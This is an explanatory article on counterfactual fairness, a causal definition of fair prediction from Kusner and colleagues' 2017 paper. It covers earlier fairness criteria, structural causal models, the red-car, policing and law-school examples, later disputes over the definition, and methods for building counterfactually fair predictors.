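# Counterfactual fairness and its law-school study (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017)

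## What problem was the definition meant to solve, and what does a reader need to know first?

Counterfactual fairness is a definition of fairness for statistical predictions about people. Under this definition, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or the other sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The definition belongs to algorithmic fairness, a field that studies how to keep automated decisions about loans, jobs, policing or university places from discriminating.

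The paper's main example is a law school that wants to predict each applicant's first-year average (FYA). The school has every applicant's entrance test score (LSAT) and college grade average (GPA), and a computer can use the records of past students to learn a formula that predicts FYA from those two scores. Suppose an applicant went to poor schools because of a history of segregated housing. Her LSAT score may be lower than it would otherwise have been. If similar disadvantages follow her into law school, her first-year grades will be lower too, and a formula that predicts low grades for her will be accurate. But if the school uses that prediction to decide whom to admit, her earlier disadvantage will also count against her in admissions. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex bias all three measures, including first-year grades.

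In the notation used here, A is the protected attribute, the characteristic on which a prediction must not discriminate. X stands for the other recorded features, Y for the real outcome, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the prediction. The school can design Ŷ, while Y may be the product of an unjust world.

### The four criteria already on offer

The simplest proposal, fairness through unawareness, leaves A out of the inputs, so that Ŷ is a function of X alone. Its weakness is that X usually carries information about A. DeDeo (2014), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, imagines a scholarship committee that treats physical fitness as a sign of persistence, when fitness may mostly reflect access to playgrounds, and so family wealth. In the law-school example, removing race from the file still leaves the LSAT score, which race has already affected. Kusner and colleagues also give a case where a predictor has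 to use A to cancel A's influence on X.

Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar people. If applicants i and j are alike apart from their protected attributes, then

Ŷ(X⁽ⁱ⁾, A⁽ⁱ⁾) ≈ Ŷ(X⁽ʲ⁾, A⁽ʲ⁾).

The criterion requires somebody to decide which people count as alike, and Kusner and colleagues objected that it does nothing about historical bias. If the school measures likeness by LSAT scores, the criterion doesn't correct for whatever lowered those scores. In a later review, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), the same four researchers complained that the criterion replaces the problem of defining fairness with that of defining a fair measure of distance between people.

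Demographic parity applies to groups. Predictions must have the same distribution in each:

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

If the school predicts a good first year for 60% of white applicants, it must also do so for 60% of black applicants. To meet this requirement, it may have to treat two otherwise very similar applicants differently because of their group. Loftus and colleagues point out that this conflicts with other intuitions about equality and is sometimes illegal.

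Equality of opportunity brings in the real outcome. Let Y = 1 mean that the student in fact earns good grades. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Among students who do well (Y = 1), the same share in each group must receive a favourable prediction. This requirement uses Y as recorded, even where discrimination affected it. A student whom discrimination kept from earning good grades has Y = 0 and is therefore excluded from the comparison.

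In an early draft, Kusner and colleagues argued that the existing definitions of fairness are all guaranteed to preserve historic biases in the data. This criticism fits equality of opportunity and unawareness, but it fits demographic parity poorly, because parity overrides every difference between the groups, whatever its origin. A better criticism of parity is that it treats a difference due to discrimination the same as one due to something harmless.

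Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) generalized this point in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They call a criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, attribute, features and outcome, which can be estimated from a large enough table of data. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity are both observational. Hardt, Price and Srebro had earlier described two situations that most people would judge differently but that produce the same joint distribution, so no observational criterion can distinguish them. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that the two can be distinguished once one specifies which variables cause which.

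### Causal models

The tool for doing so is the structural causal model, which Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, named after the structural equation models of 1940s and 1950s econometrics. A model has three ingredients:

- a set V of variables within the model, such as race, LSAT and FYA;
- a set U of background variables, which nobody observes and which no variable in V causes;
- a set F of functions, one for each variable in V, that give its value from its direct causes and from background variables.

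Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program. In LSAT = f(race, U), race and U determine the score, but changing the score would not change race. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left, and it must contain no loops. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows. In race → LSAT → Ŷ, both the score and the prediction are descendants of race, and the score is a mediator because race affects the prediction through it. The background variable U is not a descendant of race. Changing A can alter only its descendants, and most of the mathematics of counterfactual fairness follows from this rule.

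An intervention, usually written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a by replacing A's equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. A randomised trial does this physically by letting a coin flip, rather than a doctor's judgement, decide who gets the drug. A counterfactual also requires the background variables to keep the values they had for a particular person. Kusner and colleagues write Ŷ with the subscript A ← a for the prediction that a person with background U would have received had A been a.

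### A counterfactual calculation in three steps

Suppose a model has one equation, X = A + U, where X is a test score on a small scale, A is 1 for members of an advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and U is whatever else goes into the score. Being in the advantaged group adds one point. An applicant with A = 0 has a score of 2. What would she have scored in the other group?

1. Abduction: use the evidence to infer the background. Since U = X − A, her U is 2 − 0 = 2.
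2. Action: replace her value of A with the counterfactual one, so A = 1.
3. Prediction: run the equation again with the same U. X = 1 + 2 = 3.

She would have scored 3. An applicant in the advantaged group who actually scored 3 also has U = 2, so in this model the difference in their scores, X, comes entirely from A. The two applicants get the same prediction from a predictor that uses U, but not from one that uses X.

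The evidence determines U exactly here, but often abduction yields only a probability distribution over U. Suppose U is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in both groups, and the school learns only whether an applicant reached the pass mark of X = 2. If an applicant with A = 0 fails, her U must be 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. With A set to 1, she passes if U is 1 but not if U is 0, so the probability that she would have passed is 1/2. This is why the definition of counterfactual fairness compares distributions of predictions.

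### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels, which Dechter's university course slides (*Lecture 6*, 2023) present as a "ladder of causation". Many later disputes about counterfactual fairness are about which level a claim belongs to.

Association describes how often things occur together, such as how often applicants in the advantaged group pass. In the example just given, 3/4 of them pass, since only those with U = 0 fail. A large enough table of data can answer questions of this kind.

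Intervention is about what would happen across a population if somebody set a variable. If everyone were put in the advantaged group, 3/4 would pass. The number is the same as before because nothing in the model causes A. When A and the outcome share a cause, intervening on A gives a different result from observing it. Loftus and colleagues give a model in which Z affects both A and Y, and A affects Y. Suppose all of its coefficients are 1, so that A = Z + U_A and Y = A + Z + U_Y, and each background variable follows a standard normal distribution. A person one unit higher on A is then on average 1.5 units higher on Y, but raising A by one unit would raise Y by only 1. The extra 0.5 comes from Z. Fairness researchers often assume that race and sex have no such shared cause with the outcome. For example, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and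 Indirect Discrimination*, assume that nothing in their model causes the protected attribute, on the ground that it is inherent in a person.

The counterfactual level concerns a particular case, given what actually happened in it. For the applicant who failed, the answer was 1/2 rather than 3/4, because her failing is evidence about her U. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the website LessWrong, uses a game of chance to explain the extra difficulty. To work out how a game would have gone after a different move, one has to know whether the same die roll would have come up.

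No experiment can supply all of that knowledge. Loftus and colleagues describe a decision Y that depends on A and on a hidden coin flip U. Y equals A when U = 1 and 1 − A when U = 0. Half of the people in each group get Y = 1, so intervening on A changes nothing on average, but every person would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Under the rule Y = U, half of each group also gets Y = 1, but nobody's decision depends on the group. A randomised trial of any size would give the same results for both rules, so telling them apart requires knowing the equation. A school can read its own predictor's equation from the computer code, but it has to assume the equation for how race and circumstances produce an LSAT score. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are in general untestable. They accept this limitation because people commonly understand fairness as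 something owed to individuals, which averages over groups can't express.

### Where the idea came from

Lawyers were asking counterfactual questions about discrimination well before computer scientists were. In 1996 a US federal appeals court ruled against Cathy Carson, a white employee who alleged race discrimination after a white supervisor dismissed her and replaced her with another white worker. But the judges held that the race of her replacement didn't settle the matter, because the law protects persons and not classes. According to FindLaw's text of *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the central question is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". European law has a similar element. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) quotes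 the EU's Racial Equality Directive, under which direct discrimination includes treating a person less favourably than another "would be treated in a comparable situation".

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a 2001 conference paper that went online later, Pearl used the Carson question as a guideline and expressed it mathematically. His "natural direct effect" compares the rate at which an employer hires men with the rate at which it would hire them if it treated their applications as though women had sent them, with each man's qualifications unchanged. The comparison excludes any influence of sex on the qualifications themselves.

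The court asks what would have happened had the person belonged to another group and everything else stayed the same. Kusner and colleagues instead hold the background variables the same and let the test scores change as they would have changed had the person always belonged to the other group. A law school that ignores race and looks only at LSAT and GPA passes the Carson test automatically, since an applicant of another race with the same scores would get the same prediction. If race affects those scores, the same school will generally fail the test of Kusner and colleagues.

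Kusner and colleagues also described their work as the first explicitly causal approach to fairness, but an earlier one had appeared by 2015. DeDeo had argued in 2014 that moral reasoning about decisions depends on causes, and had suggested that Pearl's framework might one day provide a "moral schematic" for algorithms. Kusner and colleagues cite him for the argument, and his work doesn't contradict their claim to be first, because the method he worked out only removes the correlation between predictions and protected attributes. *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015), however, set out to study discrimination "as a causal inference problem" and gave a procedure for extracting a causal network from records of past decisions. *A Model of Selective Advantage* (2016), a thesis with a chapter on the same method, includes a claim to be the first to detect discrimination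 in databases on the basis of probabilistic causal theory.

The paper by Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain away, because it appeared in November 2016, four months before the first draft of *Counterfactual Fairness*, and covers removing discrimination as well as detecting it. In their example, race can affect a bank's loan decision directly, through the applicant's postcode, or through income. They treat the direct route as direct discrimination, the postcode route as indirect discrimination, and the income route as justified. They measure the effect along each route and alter the training data so that a model built on it will not discriminate. Kusner and colleagues cite neither this paper nor the one from 2015.

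Two more causal proposals followed within three months of the draft. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) defined discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along disallowed causal paths. They quoted the Carson question in support and named the work of Zhang and colleagues as the closest earlier work. In June, Kilbertus and colleagues defined their criteria through interventions, including interventions on proxies such as a person's name, to avoid statements about what would have happened to an individual.

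Kusner and colleagues have a narrower claim to originality, because even the individual counterfactual had a precedent, as they acknowledge, in a 2016 textbook by Pearl and two co-authors. One example there concerns the probability that changing a person's protected attribute would have changed the decision, given the decision they actually received. This works for auditing an existing process, but gives little help to someone designing a new predictor, who can't use the predictor's own output as evidence about the applicant. Kusner and colleagues turned the idea into a requirement that a new predictor must meet for each person, using only A and X as evidence. Kilbertus and colleagues, who cited the result as one possible causal definition, called modelling counterfactuals person by person "a delicate task" and added that even the effect of race on a whole group is hard to determine.

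## What exactly does counterfactual fairness require?

Kusner and colleagues put the requirement into a single equation, which is Definition 5 in their paper. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features X = x and protected attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. The two sides differ only in the subscript.

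- "X = x, A = a", after the bar, is the evidence about the person: her real features and her real group. It is the same on both sides because both sides concern the same person. It serves to infer her background variables, which is the abduction step.
- U stands for those background variables. The capital letter marks a random quantity.
- The subscript A ← a leaves A at its real value, so the left side describes the predictions she actually faces.
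- The subscript A ← a′ sets A to the other value. Her features then change as the model's equations dictate, and the predictor runs on the changed features.
- "= y", for every y, means that the whole distribution has to match, and not only its average.

In the earlier model X = A + U, a predictor that repeats the score fails this test because the applicant who scored 2 would have scored 3 in the other group. The predictor Ŷ = U passes for every applicant.

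The equation does not include the real outcome Y, so a predictor can be counterfactually fair and still useless. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that flipping a coin satisfies the definition. Accuracy is a separate goal, which the designer pursues within the definition's limits.

### What a predictor may use

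Lemma 1 of the paper gives the easiest way to comply. Any function of variables that are not descendants of A is counterfactually fair.

The proof follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. Let W be a variable that does not descend from A. Abduction infers the distribution of U from only the person's real features and group, so that distribution does not depend on the value A will be set to. The action step then replaces A's equation with that value. No chain of equations leads from A to W, so for any given U, solving the model again yields the same W whichever value A was given. The same holds for a function of several such variables, so its distribution under A ← a equals its distribution under A ← a′.

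Since background variables are never descendants of A, any predictor of the form g(U) is fair, whatever the function g.

The lemma doesn't work in reverse, because a fair predictor can take a descendant of A as an input if A's influence on the prediction cancels out. Kusner and colleagues warn that this "will not happen in general", but their first example depends on it.

### The red car

A car insurer wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars, X. The insurer can see the car but not the aggression. Members of one racial group (A = 1) like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. In the causal graph, arrows run from A to X, from U to X and from U to Y.

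To put numbers on this, treat X as a score for liking red cars and measure Y from the average accident rate, so that it can be negative. Let

X = 2A + U and Y = 3U,

where half of all drivers have A = 1, which makes the variance of A equal to 1/4, and U is independent of A with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a straight line that predicts Y from X. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

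3 / (4 × 1/4 + 1) = 3/2.

With its intercept, the line is Ŷ = 1.5X − 1.5. Suppose a driver of average aggression (U = 0) belongs to the group that likes red cars. Her X is 2, so her predicted accident rate is 1.5 above average. If she had belonged to the other group, her X would have been 0 and the prediction 1.5 below average. Changing A therefore moves the prediction by 3, although her true rate is average in both cases. The insurer overcharges one group and undercharges the other even though it never looked at race.

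Now let the insurer fit Y to X and A together. Since U = X − 2A, the outcome is exactly

Y = 3U = 3X − 6A,

and least squares gives these coefficients. When A goes from 0 to 1, the term 3X rises by 6 and the term −6A falls by 6. The prediction stays at 3U, so it is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove the general version as Lemma 3: in a linear model with this graph, regression on X alone is unfair and regression on X and A is fair.

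A regulator who judged fairness by whether the formula includes race (A) would approve the unfair predictor, which uses only X, and reject the fair one, which also uses A. The insurer needs A to work out how much of a driver's preference for red cars reflects aggression and how much reflects her group. The fair predictor is also more accurate, because race has no effect on accidents in this model and the regression on X alone overestimates the risk for a group that prefers red cars.

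Kusner and colleagues' claim that any non-constant predictor based only on X is unfair under this graph is too strong. In the model above, changing A shifts X by exactly 2, so a function that repeats every 2 units, such as sin(πX), gives the same value either way. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a similar example, in which X is a whole number, A adds 2 to it, and the outcome depends only on whether X is even. Fawkes and Evans also showed that such exceptions are rare. If all variables are discrete, then in almost every causal model the only fair functions of the recorded features are those that use only non-descendants of A. If every feature descends from A, only constant functions are fair in those models. The theorem covers functions of the features without A, so it doesn't rule out predictors like 3X − 6A.

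A predictor can also use a descendant of A by averaging it over the possible groups. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, compute what a person's features would have been in each group and give the predictor a symmetric combination of the real and counterfactual values. They present this as proof that a fair predictor needn't restrict itself to non-descendants. In the red-car model, a driver's X is U in one group and U + 2 in the other, so the average is U + 1 whichever group the driver belongs to. This average is computed from a descendant of A but depends only on U, so Lemma 1 already permits it.

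### Policing, where the same regression fails

In the paper's second example, a city predicts crime by neighbourhood to allocate police. Its analyst combines a register of residents' race A and neighbourhood X with records of their arrests Y. Race affects where people live because housing was historically segregated. U stands for socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. The graph adds one arrow to the red-car graph, from X to Y, because neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests.

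In general symbols, X = αA + βU and Y = γU + θX, where θ is the effect of the neighbourhood on arrests. Substituting U = (X − αA)/β into the equation for Y gives

Y = (γ/β + θ)X − (αγ/β)A.

Regression on X and A finds exactly this formula, because it fits the data perfectly. Writing X in terms of A and U again shows what the prediction depends on:

Ŷ = (γ + βθ)U + αθA.

The term αθA remains, so the prediction changes with race and is not counterfactually fair. The paper's supplement gives a different coefficient on U, γ − α²θv_A/(βv_U), where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. That coefficient doesn't follow from the equations, because it results from updating the covariance of A and Y for the new arrow but leaving the covariance of X and Y at its red-car value. The supplement's αθA term is correct, so the conclusion still holds.

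With the red-car numbers and θ = 1, the outcome is Y = 4U + 2A. The table compares the possible predictors in both examples.

| Example and inputs | Predictor | Change when A goes from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, X only | 1.5X − 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Red car, X and A | 3X − 6A = 3U | 0 | 0 |
| Policing, X only | 2.5X − 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Policing, X and A | 4X − 6A = 4U + 2A | 2 | 0 |
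| Policing, U only | 4U + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two examples differ because race affects arrests but not accidents. A regression on all the inputs predicts Y as closely as it can, so its predictions include any influence A has on Y. The most accurate predictions are also fair if A has no such influence, but if it has some, as in the policing example, the city has to give up some accuracy in predicting recorded arrests to be fair. In Kusner and colleagues' third example, which has the same structure as the law-school study, gender affects both a student's grades and her later success, and a regression on all the inputs is again unfair.

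### Why people with equal scores can get different predictions

Definition 5 requires that the distribution of a person's prediction be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. Checking that people from different groups with the same features get the same prediction doesn't test this, because a person's features might also have been different if they had belonged to another group.

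In the model X = A + U with the fair predictor Ŷ = U, two applicants who both score 3 can receive different predictions. If one is from the advantaged group and gained one point from her group, she has U = 2, while an applicant from the disadvantaged group has U = 3. Their predictions are 2 and 3, so the predictor rates the disadvantaged applicant higher on the same score. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that A does affect the predictions when people with equal scores are compared. For Ŷ = λU, the difference between people with equal scores in groups a and a′ is λ(a′ − a), which the supplement prints with the opposite sign. But this compares two people with different backgrounds. If either applicant is compared with herself in the other group, U stays the same and the difference is zero.

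Silva later called the equal-score comparison "not even wrong" as a measure of a causal effect, because a person who scores 3 in one group would generally not have scored 3 if they had belonged to the other.

The requirement can still be stated as a comparison between people. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves this for cases where a person's features and group together reveal the value of a latent variable behind the features. In those cases, Definition 5 is equivalent to requiring that predictions for people with the same value of that variable have the same distribution in every group. This connects the definition to individual fairness, which leaves open who counts as similar, whereas counterfactual fairness uses a causal model to decide.

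### The same distribution or the same prediction?

Two random quantities can have the same distribution and never be equal. The rule from Loftus and colleagues in which a hidden coin flip decides between A and 1 − A is an example. Used as a predictor, it satisfies Definition 5, although everyone would have received the opposite result in the other group. Fawkes and Evans use the same construction to separate the definition from a stricter one, which Kusner and colleagues state in their supplement:

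P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

A stricter version requires the two predictions themselves to agree with probability 1 ("almost surely"). Kusner and colleagues rejected it because they found it less elegant and because it would classify as unfair a predictor that adds fresh random noise in each counterfactual world. They weren't sure such a predictor was unfair.

The choice between the two versions makes no difference for most predictors. Fawkes and Evans proved that the versions are equivalent whenever the prediction is a function of the recorded inputs. Once a person's recorded inputs are fixed, her actual prediction is a single number, so the counterfactual prediction has the same distribution only if it equals that number with certainty. The proof of Lemma 1 shows that the versions are also equivalent for predictors built from U and non-descendants.

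The distinction matters for a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness protects individuals at all. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a survey of causal approaches to fairness, call the definition "somewhat ambiguous" on this point. If U is fixed at a particular value u, everything about the person is settled, and the equation has no probabilities left to compare. The outcome must then be identical in every group for every u, which they call the unit-level reading. If U is unknown, they show that the requirement is weaker and concerns only an average of individual differences, weighted by how probable each u is given the person's file. Harm to some people could then be offset by benefit to others with the same file. They consider the 2017 paper's formula a confused mixture of the two readings that amounts to the unit-level one, while the paper's phrase "distribution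 over possible predictions" points to the average.

Silva replied in 2024 that the notation was never ambiguous. The capital U in the formula denotes a random variable, and the paper's training algorithm samples it, so the probabilistic reading is the intended one. He still considers the definition individual-level, because it compares a person with herself under two values of A, not with someone else who has the same features. He thinks the cases where the distributions agree but the individual predictions differ are contrived, and that changing the definition to exclude them would be "an exercise in futility".

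Silva is right about the notation, and Fawkes and Evans's result supports him on the practical question. If a law school's causal model is correct and it computes its prediction from LSAT, GPA, race and sex, the prediction can't be counterfactually fair on average but unfair to individuals. Plecko and Bareinboim's worry applies to predictors that also depend on something outside the applicant's file, such as the hidden coin. The disagreement over labels continues. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a pretrained model for tabular data, adopts Plecko and Bareinboim's term "unit-level probabilistic", while *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), on predictors that output a set of possible outcomes, calls the notion individual-level.

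### An answer to the incompatibility theorem

A perfect forecast can fail the definition, because the definition constrains the prediction Ŷ and not the actual outcome Y. Kusner and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to know who will default on a loan. Some employers are prejudiced, and they hire a qualified person only if she belongs to the favoured group. Without the job, she is more likely to default. Group membership is then a cause of default, so a bank that predicted every default correctly and lent accordingly would be unfair by Definition 5.

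They use this separation of Ŷ from Y to respond to a well-known theorem about equality of opportunity and another criterion, predictive parity. Equality of opportunity concerns people who actually succeed. Predictive parity requires that, among people with a favourable prediction, the same share of each group succeeds, and that the groups' success rates also match among people with an unfavourable prediction.

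Suppose 50 of 100 students in one group would do well at law school, and 20 of 100 in another. A predictor identifies 80% of these students in each group (40 and 16), which satisfies equality of opportunity. It also wrongly predicts success for 10 students in the first group and 4 in the second, so 80% of its favourable predictions are right in both. But among students with unfavourable predictions, 10 of 50 in the first group would have done well (20%), against 4 of 80 in the second (5%), so predictive parity fails. When success rates differ between groups, the two criteria conflict for every predictor that identifies some but not all of the students who would succeed. Kusner and colleagues state the conflict for every predictor that leaves the outcome Y uncertain. This is slightly too broad, because a predictor that identifies every student who would succeed can satisfy both criteria and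 still make some false favourable predictions.

Kusner and colleagues first explain why the success rates differ. If nothing causes both A and Y, an association between them means that A is a cause of Y. Counterfactual fairness then rules out Y as the basis for decisions. The designer should instead target a substitute, Y_{⊥A}, which is the closest approximation to Y that uses only variables A does not cause. In the policing example, the substitute for 4U + 2A is 4U + 1. Under the model's assumptions, the substitute is independent of A, so it has the same distribution in both groups, and the difference in rates that produced the conflict is gone. They conclude that the incompatibility becomes irrelevant.

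This answer changes what is being predicted, but the theorem still holds. If a city used 4U + 1 and then counted actual arrests, it would find 2 more, on its scale, for residents with A = 1 than for others with the same prediction. Anyone who cares about recorded arrests, or first-year grades, still has to choose between the two criteria. The answer works for those who agree that the recorded outcome is the wrong thing to predict and who trust the causal model that supplies the substitute.

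Results of this kind nonetheless helped start the causal approach. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes causal definitions as a response to them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, still ranks the incompatibility of group criteria among the field's most important foundational results.

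### Must a parent's race be protected too?

Lemma 1 has the awkward consequence that a predictor can freely use the race of an applicant's mother and still be counterfactually fair, if the protected attribute is only the applicant's own race. The mother's race is a cause of the applicant's race rather than a descendant of it, so changing the applicant's race by intervention leaves the mother's race unchanged.

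Kusner and colleagues wrote that if this result seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, not the definition. They added that "typically we should expect" the set of protected attributes to be closed under ancestral relationships, meaning that it contains every direct or indirect cause of its members. If such a set includes a person's race, it also includes their mother's race.

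Some later authors took this to be a condition of the method. Fawkes and colleagues called ancestral closure "an explicit requirement" of counterfactual fairness. Plecko and Bareinboim took it to mean that a modeller must measure all the ancestors of a protected attribute and include them in the model, and objected that this is very hard to ensure. They also noted that religion and neighbourhood, for example, can be correlated through historical processes that nobody has recorded.

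Silva rejected this reading in 2024, writing that ancestral closure was "never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". The disputed paragraph came out of an exchange with reviewers at ICML, another machine-learning conference, where the paper was first submitted. Silva took responsibility for its confusing wording. He thought the heading, "Ancestral closure of protected attributes", should have made clear that the definition allows the use of A's ancestors. People choose which attributes to protect before the method begins, and that choice is a value judgement. Seeing the causal graph may persuade them to add an ancestor to the list, but they don't have to.

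The paper supports him, because neither Definition 5 nor the proof of Lemma 1 mentions closure. The phrase "typically we should expect" did make it easy to read the paper the other way. Closure would also be a poor general rule. Reckless driving can cause a disability, but a car insurer that treats disability as a protected attribute has no reason to treat recklessness as one.

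## How is a counterfactually fair predictor built?

By Lemma 1, a designer can build a counterfactually fair predictor from background variables and from recorded features that do not descend from A. Nobody observes the background variables, so Kusner and colleagues infer them from a causal model with an algorithm called FairLearning. Later methods differ from FairLearning mainly in what they use instead of a hand-written model.

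### FairLearning, step by step

The designer supplies a causal model M and a record of A, X and Y for each past student. The predictor has the form g_θ(U, W), where W is the set of features that do not descend from A and θ is the set of numbers adjusted in training, such as regression coefficients.

1. For each past student, draw m samples of her background variables from P_M(U | x, a), their distribution under the model given her features and group. This is the abduction step. When the distribution has no simple formula, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, can approximate it.
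2. Replace her record with m copies, each containing one sampled U.
3. Choose the θ that gives the smallest average error on the enlarged table.
4. For a new applicant, infer U in the same way and report the average of g_θ(U, W) over its distribution.

Step 3 minimises the loss

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(y⁽ⁱ⁾, g_θ(U⁽ⁱ⁾, w⁽ⁱ⁾)) | x⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ⁱ⁾ ],

where n is the number of past students and ℓ is the error of one prediction, for example its square. The m samples approximate the expectation over U⁽ⁱ⁾.

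The school still needs an applicant's race and sex to infer U by abduction, although g_θ doesn't take them as inputs. The school can use first-year grades, the outcome Y, to fit the causal model, but not to infer a new applicant's U, because the applicant has no grades yet.

Lemma 1 guarantees that g_θ(U, W) is fair, but in step 4 the applicant receives an average, which can depend on her group. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the school learns only whether X = A + U reaches 2. Let U be equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let g(U) = U. An applicant with A = 0 who fails has a U of 0 or 1, so the school reports the average, 0.5. If she had belonged to the group with A = 1, the school would have reported a different number. With U = 0 she would still have failed, and the school would have reported 0, because only applicants with U = 0 fail in that group. With U = 1 she would have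 passed, and the school would have reported 2, the average of the passing values 1, 2 and 3. This problem doesn't arise when A and X determine U exactly.

### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to supply the model, which require increasingly strong assumptions.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that do not descend from A. The designer has to know which features A affects, but needs no equations or background variables. But race and sex come so early in life that they affect almost all recorded features. Kusner and colleagues believed that they affected every recorded feature in the law-school study.

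At Level 2, the designer postulates unobserved causes, such as a student's "knowledge", that influence several recorded features at once. She has to assume that each cause exists, that A does not affect it, and that her equations correctly describe how the scores depend on it. The equations can be probabilistic, so two students of the same race, sex and knowledge may have different scores. The predictor then uses only the knowledge inferred from the scores and treats the remaining variation in them as noise.

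At Level 3, every equation is deterministic and ends in an error term, as in score = f(race, sex) + e. Once the designer has estimated f, she can calculate e by subtraction and use it as an input to the predictor. Kusner and colleagues expect this approach to extract the most information, because e keeps everything in the score that race and sex did not contribute. But the designer must assume that e would have been the same had the student belonged to another group.

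Subtracting the part of a score that group membership predicts doesn't guarantee a fair predictor. Suppose a student's score is X = (1 + A)U, where A is 0 or 1 depending on the group and U averages zero in both groups. Both groups then have the same average score, so a regression of X on A leaves X itself as the residual. But a student with U = 1 has a residual of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, so a predictor built on that residual would be unfair.

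### Why not simply regress race and sex out?

One NeurIPS reviewer of "Counterfactual Fairness" doubted that the law-school problem needed a Bayesian model. The reviewer suggested regressing race and sex out of LSAT, GPA and FYA, then using the first principal component of the residuals (the weighted sum that varies most from student to student) as "knowledge". The reviewer thought the paper was already doing something close to this.

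At Level 3, the study's Fair Add predictor regresses LSAT and GPA separately on race and sex, then fits a second regression to predict FYA from the two residuals. It doesn't need a principal component, because the second regression weights the residuals by how well they predict grades. A principal component of the two scores would be calculated without using grades, and one that included the FYA residual couldn't be calculated for applicants, who have no FYA yet.

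The reviewer's idea is closer to Level 2, where the aim is to find one factor behind several scores. Suppose that the GPA residual is K + e_G and the LSAT residual is K + e_L, where K is knowledge. All three terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for K, 1 for e_G and 4 for e_L. The Bayesian estimate of K is

(GPA residual + 0.25 × LSAT residual) / 2.25.

Inferring a student's latent knowledge gives the noisier LSAT residual a quarter of the GPA residual's weight. The first principal component instead gives the LSAT residual about 3.3 times the GPA residual's weight, because a noisier score varies more. If both scores were equally noisy, the two methods would rank students identically.

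The reviewer was right that the core of the method is simple. The Bayesian model adds better weights, a measure of how uncertain each student's K is, and the option of using nonlinear equations, but it provides no evidence that K exists or that race does not affect it.

Residuals can also be used to correct features. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) calculate each error term by subtraction, then recompute the features from the equations with A set to a baseline value. If X = A + U, a student in the advantaged group who scored 3 gets a corrected score of 2. They make this correction only along the causal paths that the designer considers unfair.

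### Penalising the counterfactual gap

Another family of methods lets the predictor use any feature, but penalises it during training if it gives a person and her counterfactual self different predictions. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, give the general form:

total loss = average prediction error + λ × average counterfactual gap.

The gap can be the squared difference between the predictions from a person's real and counterfactual features. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and raising λ reduces the gap at the expense of accuracy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* that a penalty can't guarantee that the gap closes completely.

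The method needs counterfactual features for every training example. Grari and colleagues get them from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first network turns a person's record into a distribution over U, and the second rebuilds X and Y from U and A. Running the second network with the same U but a different A produces the person's counterfactual record. The designer specifies a causal graph, but the networks learn the equations. Some information about A tends to leak into the inferred U, so Grari and colleagues train a third network to predict A from U and adjust the first network until those predictions fail. This approach also works for a continuous attribute such as age.

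However, a U that is independent of A can still be the wrong U. Kusner and colleagues had already objected that such penalties are neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. Suppose that X = A + U, with U distributed symmetrically around zero. A second model, in which X = A − U for the advantaged group and X = U for everyone else, would produce exactly the same data, and U is independent of A in both. If a disadvantaged student is one point above her group's average, she would have been one point above the other group's average under the first model and one point below it under the second.

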